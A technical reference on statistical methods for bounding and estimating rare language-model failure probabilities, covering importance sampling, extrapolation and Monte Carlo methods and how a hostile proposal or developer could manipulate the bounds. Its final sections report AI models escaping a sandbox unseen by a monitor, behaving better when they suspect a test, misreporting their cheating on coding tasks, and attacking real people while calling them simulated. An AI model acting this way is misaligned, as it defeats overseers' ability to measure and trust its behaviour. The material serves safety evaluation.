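| Possible wordings W | Sum over 1,000 wordings found | Capped bound, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
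| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 8.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻⁷ | 8.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10¹² | 10⁻¹³ | 8.5 × 10⁻⁵ |

The capped bound stays the same because the evaluator counts failures instead of adding up their probabilities. Plain sampling has the same advantage, which is why it did much better in the last two rows of Nazeri and colleagues' results.

Judging partial texts reduces the problem when the opening words determine the verdict, because one node then covers every later wording, but it does not help if the judge needs to read the whole answer. Wadhwa and colleagues had the same difficulty with harmless outputs, because a refusal has many possible phrasings, most of them too improbable for their program to resolve. In 301 cases, a reasoning model decided to refuse a toxic request before writing its answer, but the program could certify only one of these answers as safe.

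An evaluator with a capped proposal can use both kinds of bound. The evaluator can add up the target probabilities of the distinct failing outputs in the sample, and this sum is certain to be at most μ. Reporting the larger of the sum and q(F)/c therefore does not lower the confidence level.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

The remaining methods estimate μ without bounding it. In Logit Path Extrapolation, Pernice and Aranguri measure failures in a series of models between the target and a less safe variant, where failures are common, and extend the trend to the target. At each token, they mix the two models' logits:

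mixed logits = θ·(target's logits) + (1 − θ)·(less safe model's logits).

At θ = 1 this is the target, and at θ = 0 it is the less safe model. They observed that the logarithm of the failure rate is roughly a straight line in θ as long as the rate is not close to 1. The procedure is as follows:

1. Start at θ = 0.95 and lower it in steps of 0.05, drawing ten outputs each time, until at least half of them fail.
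2. Move back towards θ = 1, drawing between 13 and 100 outputs at each step, until a step produces no failures.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the failure rates below 50%, and read off its value at θ = 1.

If fewer than two steps produce any failures, the estimate defaults to 10⁻⁶.

Pernice and Aranguri tested this on Qwen 3 4B. Their less safe model was a copy with the direction associated with refusal removed. They started with 200 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful prompts, and kept those that led to no failure in 100 outputs. They then divided these prompts into two groups by whether the target failed at least once in 100,000 outputs, and checked how well each method separated the groups. Logit Path Extrapolation did as well as plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer outputs, and it did better than importance sampling.

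The experiment measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen prompt from the failing group gets a higher estimate than one from the other group. AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so it would be the same if every estimate were 100 times too high. The 30-fold saving therefore applies to ranking prompts, and the experiment does not establish how accurately the method estimates μ. The groups are also noisy, since a prompt with μ = 10⁻⁵ has a 37% chance of showing no failure in 100,000 outputs.

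The importance-sampling baseline was also simple. It drew every output from the less safe copy, whereas Angell and colleagues used tuned steering, mixing and switching back to the target model. A better proposal distribution might have narrowed the gap.

Extrapolation magnifies sampling errors. Suppose the failure rate is 40% at θ = 0.5 and 4% at θ = 0.6. A straight line through these points on a log scale falls tenfold with each step of 0.1 and reaches 4 × 10⁻⁶ at θ = 1. With 100 outputs at θ = 0.6, the evaluator could easily observe two failures or eight instead of four. The estimate would then be 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ or 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, a thousandfold difference. Fitting more points reduces this error, but more samples can't correct the error that arises if the trend bends beyond the last point measured. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line is an empirical observation and may not hold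 elsewhere. Extrapolation can also mislead if the two models fail in different ways, including when someone has designed the less safe model to distort the estimate.

The method needs only a pass or fail result for each run, so an evaluator could apply it to a long conversation or to an automated attack with many attempts, where computing importance weights would be harder.

### Rewriting outputs with a Markov chain

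Physicists and chemists have long studied rare events by making small random changes to a simulated system and keeping those that lead towards the event. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, apply this approach to text. They give each output a numerical score φ(y) and aim to sample from

p(y)·exp(−λ·φ(y))/Z(λ),

where λ sets the strength and direction of the bias, and Z(λ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. With a negative λ, high scores become more common.

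The program starts from an ordinary output, cuts it at a random point, and has the model write a new ending. If the score moves in the desired direction, the program keeps the new version. Otherwise, it accepts the new version only with some probability. In an example from Dorman and colleagues' conference slides, a fall in the score from 2.26 to 0.91 had an 87% chance of acceptance. After enough steps, the outputs follow the biased distribution. The program repeats this at 20 values of λ and combines the results to estimate both the unknown constants Z(λ) and the probability of each score under the original model.

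The experiments used a model with eight million parameters that writes children's stories. The two scores were reading difficulty and the log-probability of the text, so neither measured harm. The slides report probabilities as low as 10⁻¹⁴ from about a million samples. The texts that scored as most difficult were often repetitive rather than difficult, with one syllable repeated dozens of times inside a single "word".

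The samples behind these estimates are not independent, as with Wu and Hilton's random walk, so Clopper–Pearson does not apply. Dorman and colleagues instead computed approximate confidence intervals by resampling whole chains. But doubling the number of steps changed some of the rarest estimates by nearly their own size, and plain sampling cannot check a value of 10⁻¹⁴. Dorman and colleagues consider the estimates likely to have the right order of magnitude.

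The method also needs a score that changes gradually. If the judge answers only yes or no, and nearly always no, the chain has no signal to follow. Dorman and colleagues suggest building a smoother substitute score in such cases, and Yang and colleagues' surrogate in Iterative Unalignment has a similar purpose. However, the evaluator does not need access to the model's weights.

### Moving samples to promising texts

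Another approach generates many outputs in parallel. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained a predictor to estimate from a partial text how likely it is to end in the target behaviour. During generation, the program copies the partial texts most likely to do so, drops the less likely ones, and adjusts the weights to compensate.

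Weighted Ensemble sampling, which Liu and colleagues adapted from physical simulations, needs no training. It starts with N empty texts, each with weight 1/N, and the target model adds a few tokens to each. The program sorts the partial texts into bins and redraws them so that every bin has about the same number of texts but keeps its total weight. Suppose 90 of 100 texts are in an ordinary bin and ten are in a promising one. After redrawing, each bin has 50 texts, each with weight 0.018 in the ordinary bin and 0.002 in the promising one. These steps repeat until the outputs are complete, and the estimate is the total weight of the failures.

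Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased, however the program chooses the bins. Good bins only make it more precise. The best version in their tests grouped texts first by the model's internal activations and later by the judge's score, because the score of a short text is a weak predictor of how it will end.

One test estimated the probability that a small story-writing model would produce toxic text from a given prompt, which was about 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Averaged over 40 runs of 14,336 samples each, the estimates from the best versions of the method came within 5% of the reference value. This agreement was partly luck, because the reference value was based on only about 13 failures in a million plain samples and has a standard error of about 28%. Estimates from single runs had a standard deviation of about 1.6 times the true probability. Liu and colleagues estimate a roughly twofold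 gain over plain sampling. Using the judge's score alone was less efficient than plain sampling.

In the same test, estimates from twisted sequential Monte Carlo and from Angell et al.'s importance sampling varied even more from run to run. We calculate from the reported standard deviations that both methods did worse than plain sampling with the same number of samples.

Liu and colleagues also tested harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per run and five runs per request. Weighted Ensemble had the smallest errors of the three methods.

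| Failure probability from 10,000 plain samples | Weighted Ensemble | Angell and colleagues' method | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Plain sampling, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 14% | 31% | 54% | 9% |
| 3.8% | 16% | 44% | 79% | 7% |
| 0.25% | 26% | 129% | 100% | 28% |

We calculated the last column separately from the experiment. It shows the standard error of plain sampling with the same total number of samples. Failures were so common in this test that no method could improve much on plain sampling, so the results support choosing Weighted Ensemble over the competing methods but not over plain sampling.

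A Weighted Ensemble estimate is unbiased and never negative, so Markov's inequality can turn it into a lower bound without a cap. Clopper–Pearson does not apply within a run because many of the final texts continue from copies of the same beginning and so are not independent.

Liu and colleagues point out that Weighted Ensemble also has an advantage when the definition of failure changes after the experiment. When they lowered the toxicity threshold so that more texts counted as failures, Weighted Ensemble's old samples still gave an estimate close to the new probability. The proposals built for the narrower definition gave estimates about 60% too low. A capped proposal would also miss many of the new failures, but its lower bound would remain valid.

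### Forecasts over many prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) instead predict how bad the worst prompt will be once a model receives far more prompts than the developer tested. Parulekar and Liu describe the method as estimating the failure probability for each test prompt, then using extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to forecast how risk grows with the number of prompts. Dorman and colleagues note that the method worked on commercial models from the Claude 3 and 3.5 families.

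As a simplified example, suppose 1% of the test prompts have a failure probability above 10⁻⁶, and 0.1% have one above 10⁻⁴. If the pattern continues, 0.01% of prompts have one above 10⁻². A developer who tested 1,000 prompts may not have seen any this bad, but should expect about ten among 100,000. Angell and colleagues' forecast uses the observed share of prompts below a threshold, so it cannot extrapolate beyond the worst prompt tested.

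Pernice and Aranguri caution that such a trend may mostly reflect how prompts in a dataset differ in harmfulness, rather than how a model's outputs vary in a given situation. The approach also depends on good estimates for the individual prompts. Dorman and colleagues suggest that their methods could supply these estimates, and Parulekar and Liu suggest the same of theirs. Lower bounds would be a poor substitute because they can fall short of μ by very different factors on different prompts, and so distort the trend.

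### Scoring the estimates

Comparing methods requires a way to score their errors, and the ranking can depend on the score. Wu and Hilton's Itakura–Saito loss is infinite when an estimate is zero, and so is the squared error of the logarithm. Parulekar and Liu therefore propose a loss that stays finite. For a true probability μ and an estimate x, it is

∫ (t − μ)·(t + ζ)^(−ρ) dt, integrated from t = μ to t = x.

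The small constant ζ keeps the loss finite at x = 0. The exponent ρ controls how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. The loss is a proper scoring rule for any ρ, so a forecaster minimises the expected loss by reporting an honest estimate.

If we ignore ζ, an exponent of 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss, which penalises an estimate ten times too low nearly five times as heavily as one ten times too high. An exponent of 1.5 penalises both errors equally.

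Parulekar and Liu used the loss to compare methods on Wu and Hilton's benchmark of small models and random prompts. Their own method repeatedly discards the internal activations furthest from producing the target token and multiplies the fractions that survive, so seven rounds that each keep a tenth give an estimate of 10⁻⁷. An older method splits activations into two parts and recombines them as if the parts were independent, which tends to overestimate the rarest probabilities. When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, the new method was better on the one-layer and four-layer models and about the same on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted more, the older method could score better because it tends to overestimate. The importance-sampling methods often found no failures for the rarest tokens and gave estimates of zero.

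None of these losses is suitable for a lower confidence bound, which is meant to be below μ. A fairer test would be to run the method many times on failures of known probability, check that the bound exceeds μ no more often than the stated confidence allows, and then compare how close to μ it typically comes.

### How the methods compare

The last column lists the rarest failures in the experiments described so far. It is not a limit on what each method could measure.

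| Method | What it guarantees | Access needed | Rarest failures tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped proposal | Lower bound with stated confidence | Token probabilities, or only outputs for best-of-N | Worked examples only |
| Plain sampling | Lower and upper bounds with stated confidence | Outputs | About 1/n with n samples |
| Importance sampling without a cap | Unbiased estimate, and a lower bound with the right calculation | Token probabilities of the target and the proposal | 10⁻⁹, on artificial events |
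| Tree search (Nazeri and colleagues) | Certain lower bound | Token probabilities and activations | Bounds down to 10⁻⁴⁰, true values mostly unknown |
| BEAVER (Wadhwa and colleagues) | Certain lower and upper bounds | Token probabilities | Above 10%, in short outputs |
| Beam search (Cooper and colleagues) | Certain lower bound | Token probabilities and the memorised text | About 10⁻³ |
| Logit Path Extrapolation | None | Logits of the target and a less safe model | About 10⁻⁵, for ranking prompts |
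| Markov chain (Dorman and colleagues) | Approximate confidence interval | Outputs, including new endings for partial texts | 10⁻¹⁴, without an independent check |
| Weighted Ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Unbiased estimate, and a lower bound by Markov's inequality | New endings for partial texts, and activations for the best version | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Estimate only, in the tests above | Token probabilities and a trained predictor | About 10⁻⁵ |
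| Forecasts over many prompts | None | A failure probability for each test prompt | Depends on the method used for each prompt |

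## What manipulation can and cannot do to the bound

An evaluator may have little reason to trust the source of a proposal distribution. A model trained to cause failures may learn a shortcut that produces only one kind of failure, and a developer that supplies a less safe copy of its own model may prefer a copy that fails in few ways. The lower bound remains valid in almost all such cases. It is more likely to be wrong if the judge flags failures that didn't occur, or if the target model behaves differently in a test than with real users.

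### A hostile proposal

If the evaluator computes exact weights, the expected value of the importance-sampling estimate is the total probability, under the target distribution, of the failures that the proposal can produce. The designer can choose which failures the proposal leaves out but cannot raise the expected value above the true failure probability μ.

It is easy to manipulate a proposal so that it never samples a failure. The estimate and the lower bound are then both zero, and the samples look the same as those from an unmanipulated proposal that produced no failures.

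The designer can also choose a proposal that occasionally produces a large overestimate. Suppose the proposal fails with probability 5.1 × 10⁻⁵, with failures in the same proportions as under the target. In 95% of experiments with 1,000 outputs, no failure appears and the estimate is zero. In most of the others, one failure appears and the estimate is 19.5μ. This is nearly the largest overestimate possible at that frequency, since Markov's inequality allows an estimate of 20μ or more in at most 5% of experiments. Even so, the Markov bound at 95% confidence is only 0.975μ after one failure. It exceeds μ when two or more failures appear, which happens in about one experiment in 800.

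### Who computes the likelihoods

These guarantees fail if somebody reports false probabilities. In the earlier worked example, 50 of 1,000 outputs failed, each with a weight of 0.01, so the estimate was 5 × 10⁻⁴. If the proposal's designer reports q(y) for those 50 outputs at a hundredth of its true value, the estimate rises to 0.05. Exact weights should average about 1, so the evaluator could check the average over all 1,000 outputs. But the false reports raise that average by only about 0.05, which could easily be within normal sampling noise.

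The evaluator can remove this risk by drawing the samples. At each token, the less safe model u outputs a list of probabilities, and the evaluator builds a distribution from them and samples the token from it. The designer then can't misreport q, because q is by definition the distribution the evaluator used. The capping rule min(a·p, λ·u) keeps every token within its limit whatever probabilities u outputs, and false ones only amount to using a different, probably worse, u.

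If someone else draws the samples, they can also discard outputs. Choosing one of N outputs from a proposal with cap c can raise the cap to as much as c·N, by the same argument as for best-of-N. If a contractor secretly generates ten outputs for each one delivered and favours failures, an evaluator who divides by c could report a bound ten times too high.

The evaluator still has to know the target's probabilities, p. Angell and colleagues needed the model's weights to build their proposals. They suggest that future methods might need only an interface that lets the evaluator write the start of an answer and read the next token's probabilities. But the developer would then compute p, and could hide a failure by underreporting its probability, which would make the bound too low. Overreporting could make the bound invalid. The evaluator could compare the reported probabilities of common tokens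 with their frequency in ordinary outputs, but for a token that appears once in a million outputs this check would take millions of samples. An independent evaluator therefore needs to run the target model or use best-of-N, which requires no token probabilities.

### The two-insults example

The reader who proposed the token cap in May 2026 gave an example of how a less safe model can mislead an evaluator. The target model calls the user a "numbskull" once in 1,000,000 outputs and a "buffoon" once in 100,000, so μ is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. The less safe model often says "numbskull" but almost never says "buffoon". Pernice and Aranguri's Logit Path Extrapolation, which mixes the two models' logits and extends the trend in failures back to the target, would then estimate μ at about 10⁻⁶.

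We calculated one version of this example, in which the less safe model says "numbskull" half the time and "buffoon" with probability 10⁻⁷, and otherwise writes like the target. The table shows how often each insult appears as the target's share of the mixture, θ, increases.

| θ | "Numbskull" | "Buffoon" | Either insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.1% | 5.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.1% |
| 0.40 | 0.40% | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.40% |
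| 0.70 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.87 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 (target) | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

With 100 outputs at each step, the evaluator would rarely see a failure beyond θ = 0.4. On a log scale, a straight line through the first two rows reaches 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ at θ = 1, a tenth of the true value. The trend levels off only near θ = 0.87, where failures are far too rare to observe.

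Training the less safe model to cause more failures may not help, because the model may not learn to use "buffoon", the insult that the target is more likely to use. It could instead learn to make "numbskull" so likely that the target has little influence on the mixture. If it gives "numbskull" log-odds of 200, the mixture outputs that word more than 99.9% of the time even with θ = 0.9. Training that rewards failures would then do almost nothing to make "buffoon" more likely.

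With a cap of 1,000 on the complete output, the results depend on which insults the proposal amplifies.

| Insults amplified | Failure rate q(F) | q(F)/c |
|---|---|---|
| "Numbskull" only | 0.1% | 10⁻⁶ |
| "Buffoon" only | 1% | 10⁻⁵ |
| Both | 1.1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

A proposal that uses both insults fails 11 times as often as one that uses only "numbskull", so training now rewards finding "buffoon". An evaluator who draws 1,000 outputs from the proposal that uses both can expect 11 failures, which would give a lower bound on μ of 6.2 × 10⁻⁶ with 95% confidence.

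Pernice and Aranguri liked the idea but replied that it is closer to importance sampling than to extrapolation, because it is a way of choosing the distribution to sample from. The reader agreed but suggested that capped mixtures might also improve extrapolation if the failure rate still followed a straight line, which was uncertain.

Dividing by the cap amounts to extrapolating with a fixed slope. If a proposal amplifies every failure by the cap c, then q(F) = c·μ, and a graph of ln q(F) against ln c is a line of slope 1 that reaches ln μ at c = 1. Dividing an observed failure rate by c follows this line back to c = 1. If the proposal amplifies some failures by less than c, the result is too low, but apart from sampling error it is never too high, whereas extrapolating with a slope fitted to data can err in either direction.

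### Why the cap favours the ideal proposal

The example illustrates a general result, which we derived for this reference. When c·μ is at most 1, a proposal can reach the highest failure rate that the cap allows, c·μ, in only one way:

q(y) = c·p(y) for every failing output y.

The cap lets a proposal amplify each failure by at most c. A proposal that fails as often as the cap allows must therefore amplify every failure by exactly c, because no failure can exceed the limit to offset a shortfall in another. It then produces failures in the same proportions as the target does. This is the ideal shape described earlier, so the unevenness term in Yang and colleagues' variance formula is zero and q(F)/c equals μ.

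A proposal that comes close to the maximum must also come close to the ideal shape. Suppose it reaches 90% of the highest possible failure rate, so that q(F) = 0.9·c·μ. Dividing q(y) ≤ c·p(y) by q(F) gives

q(y|F) ≤ p(y|F)/0.9,

and it follows that moving at most 10% of the probability would turn one distribution of failures into the other. That 10% could still include a whole kind of failure that the proposal never produces.

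The per-token budget allows the ideal proposal as long as the evaluator counts the realised ratio against the budget. The likelihood ratio of a partial text is an average of the ratios of the full texts it could become, so under the ideal proposal it never exceeds c. The next token therefore never requires more than the remaining budget.

A limit on KL divergence favours the same shape, but much more weakly. With a limit of ln 1,000 (6.9 nats), we calculate that a proposal can fail 66% of the time using both insults and 55% of the time using only "numbskull". Omitting the more common insult therefore reduces its failure rate by a sixth, compared with ten elevenths under a likelihood ratio cap of 1,000.

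The argument fails once c·μ exceeds 1, which in the example happens when c is above about 91,000. With a cap of 100,000, the proposal can include "buffoon" in every output, and with a cap of 1,000,000 it can do the same with "numbskull". Training then does not reward finding a second insult. The bound remains valid, but with a cap of 1,000,000 it cannot exceed 10⁻⁶. An evaluator who does not know μ can watch for a failure rate close to 1 among the proposal's outputs. Since q(F) is at most c·μ, such a rate means that c is near or above 1/μ, and the evaluator can lower the cap and draw new samples.

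The result also assumes that the proposal aims to fail as often as possible, but an untrusted model may have other aims. If it recognises what the evaluator is measuring, it can behave well and produce a bound near zero. The evaluator cannot detect this from the failure rate, because the maximum rate, c·μ, depends on the unknown μ. Using several less safe models from different sources would give some protection, since each yields a valid bound and the evaluator can report the highest after correcting for the number tried.

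### False alarms and misses by the judge

The event F is the set of outputs the judge flags, so the bound applies to flagged outputs and may not hold for real failures. Suppose the target fails with probability 10⁻⁶, and the judge wrongly flags a harmless output with probability 10⁻⁴. With a cap of 1,000, a proposal trained to trigger the judge could raise false alarms to 10% of outputs and real failures to 0.1%. In 1,000 outputs, the evaluator would expect about 100 false alarms and one real failure. The lower bound would be about 8.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is correct for flagged outputs but 85 times the real failure probability.

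Checking the flagged outputs by hand corrects this. The cap inequality holds for any event, so the evaluator can define F as the outputs that the judge flags and a person confirms. With one confirmed failure, the bound falls to 5.1 × 10⁻⁸. In the earlier worked example, the judge flagged 50 of 1,000 outputs. If reviewers confirm 30 of them, the bound drops from 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.2 × 10⁻⁵. Reviewers don't need to read the other 950 outputs, because any failures among them would only raise the bound.

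If even the flagged outputs are too many to read, the evaluator can review each with a fixed probability, such as 40%, and divide the resulting limit by 0.4. With 12 confirmed failures in this smaller sample, the bound would be 1.7 × 10⁻⁵. As with any definition of F, the reviewers need to settle their criteria before they see the outputs.

A language-model judge may give different verdicts on the same output. The bound then applies to the average probability of a flag. If J(y) is the probability that the judge flags output y, multiplying both sides of q(y) ≤ c·p(y) by J(y) and summing over all outputs gives the usual inequality. This requires J(y) to be the same whichever model wrote the output, so the judge's input should not reveal that an output came from a proposal.

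Reviewers can also dismiss real failures. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested whether Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, would cheat on programming tasks. An automated grader flagged some runs, but peralice nearly dismissed these as grader errors because of the model's own account of its work. Closer inspection showed that the model had misreported numbers that appeared in its code. Dismissing such cases would weaken a lower bound but not invalidate it.

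AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, used an automated monitor to detect cheating in its own tests. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and ran it on examples of cheating that people had identified to estimate how many cases it missed. Because the monitor might still miss some, AISI describes its counts as lower bounds. They are lower bounds only to the extent that the revisions removed the false alarms.

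Misses may become more common as models improve. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. In one experiment, AISI asked models to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Claude Mythos 5.2, another Anthropic model, escaped the weakest sandbox without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused.

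If a judge misses 45% of the target's failures, the bound cannot exceed 55% of the true failure probability. Dividing by 0.55 corrects for this only if that detection rate is accurate for the target's own failures. A rate measured on examples that people found by hand may be too high, because failures that are hard for people to notice may also be hard for the judge. Undetected failures contribute nothing to the bound, and Angell and colleagues warn that a capable misaligned system could produce harm that escapes detection altogether.

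### The gap between test and deployment

A bound on μ applies to the prompt, settings and surroundings of the test. Write p′ for the distribution of the model's outputs in deployment, and suppose that no output is more than k times as likely in the test as in deployment:

p(y) ≤ k·p′(y) for every output y.

Summing over the failures gives μ ≤ k·p′(F), and combining this with the cap inequality gives

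p′(F) ≥ q(F)/(c·k).

The two limits multiply, as token caps do. With k = 10, the bound in the worked example falls from 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.9 × 10⁻⁶. The evaluator only needs failures as a group to be at most k times as likely in the test, so the limit does not have to hold for every output.

For a single answer to a fixed prompt, k is 1 if the evaluator uses the exact prompt and settings of the deployed system, because the model then has no information that distinguishes evaluation from deployment. Odd text from the proposal may make the target suspicious partway through an answer, but k is still 1. The evaluator computes p(y) by running the unmodified target on the original prompt, so p(y) is the probability that the deployed model would write exactly that text.

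The gap appears when the evaluator writes the prompts or simulates the files, websites and other people that an agent deals with. Even an innocent difference in wording can make k very large. For one pair of paraphrases, Angell and colleagues' estimates for Phi-4 differed by a factor of about 200,000. The evaluator can compute token probabilities under both prompts if it has both, but often nobody knows in advance what a deployed agent will encounter.

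A model's suspicion that it is being tested creates a further difference. 凤凰网 reports that in 96% of runs of one AISI pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that some properties that monitoring relies on are weakening faster than they had expected.

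A model can consider that it may be being tested without changing what it does. Anthropic looked for such changes by examining Mythos 5.2's internal activations during automated audits. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that a judge linked awareness of a test to a specific choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how large the effect was, or whether it made behaviour better or worse. An evaluator would need to know both the size and the direction of the effect to choose k.

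In a small experiment, peralice measured the effect on cheating. The task gave the model an obvious opportunity to cheat, and Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs. When the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence reduced the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the findings very tentative. By the cap inequality, rates of 34% and 7% mean that removing the sentence makes at least one output at least 4.9 times as likely.

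If models behave better when they suspect a test, a lower bound from the test still holds in deployment, but it may be much too low. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of test runs and never fails in those runs. When it suspects nothing, it fails with probability 10⁻⁴. Its failure probability in the test is then 4 × 10⁻⁶. If it never suspects a test in deployment, its failure probability there is 10⁻⁴, which is 25 times as high.

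The opposite case can make the bound invalid, because a model may do things in a test that it would not do to real people. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an AISI security test in which Mythos 5, an earlier Anthropic model, tried to attack real people unrelated to the task. In simulated repetitions, the model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the simulation. If a model attacks only when it believes that no real person will be harmed, its failure rate could be far higher in tests than in deployment.

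Some evidence also weighs against dismissing such failures as products of the test. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

An evaluator can address part of this problem by defining F to include only failures in which the model's written reasoning never mentions a test or simulation. The same cap and samples give a valid bound on this narrower event, provided the evaluator chooses the definition in advance. The narrower bound excludes failures that the model openly excuses as simulated, but not those where the model has the same belief and does not write it down. AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified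 content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The experiment did not measure how often models do this without being told to.
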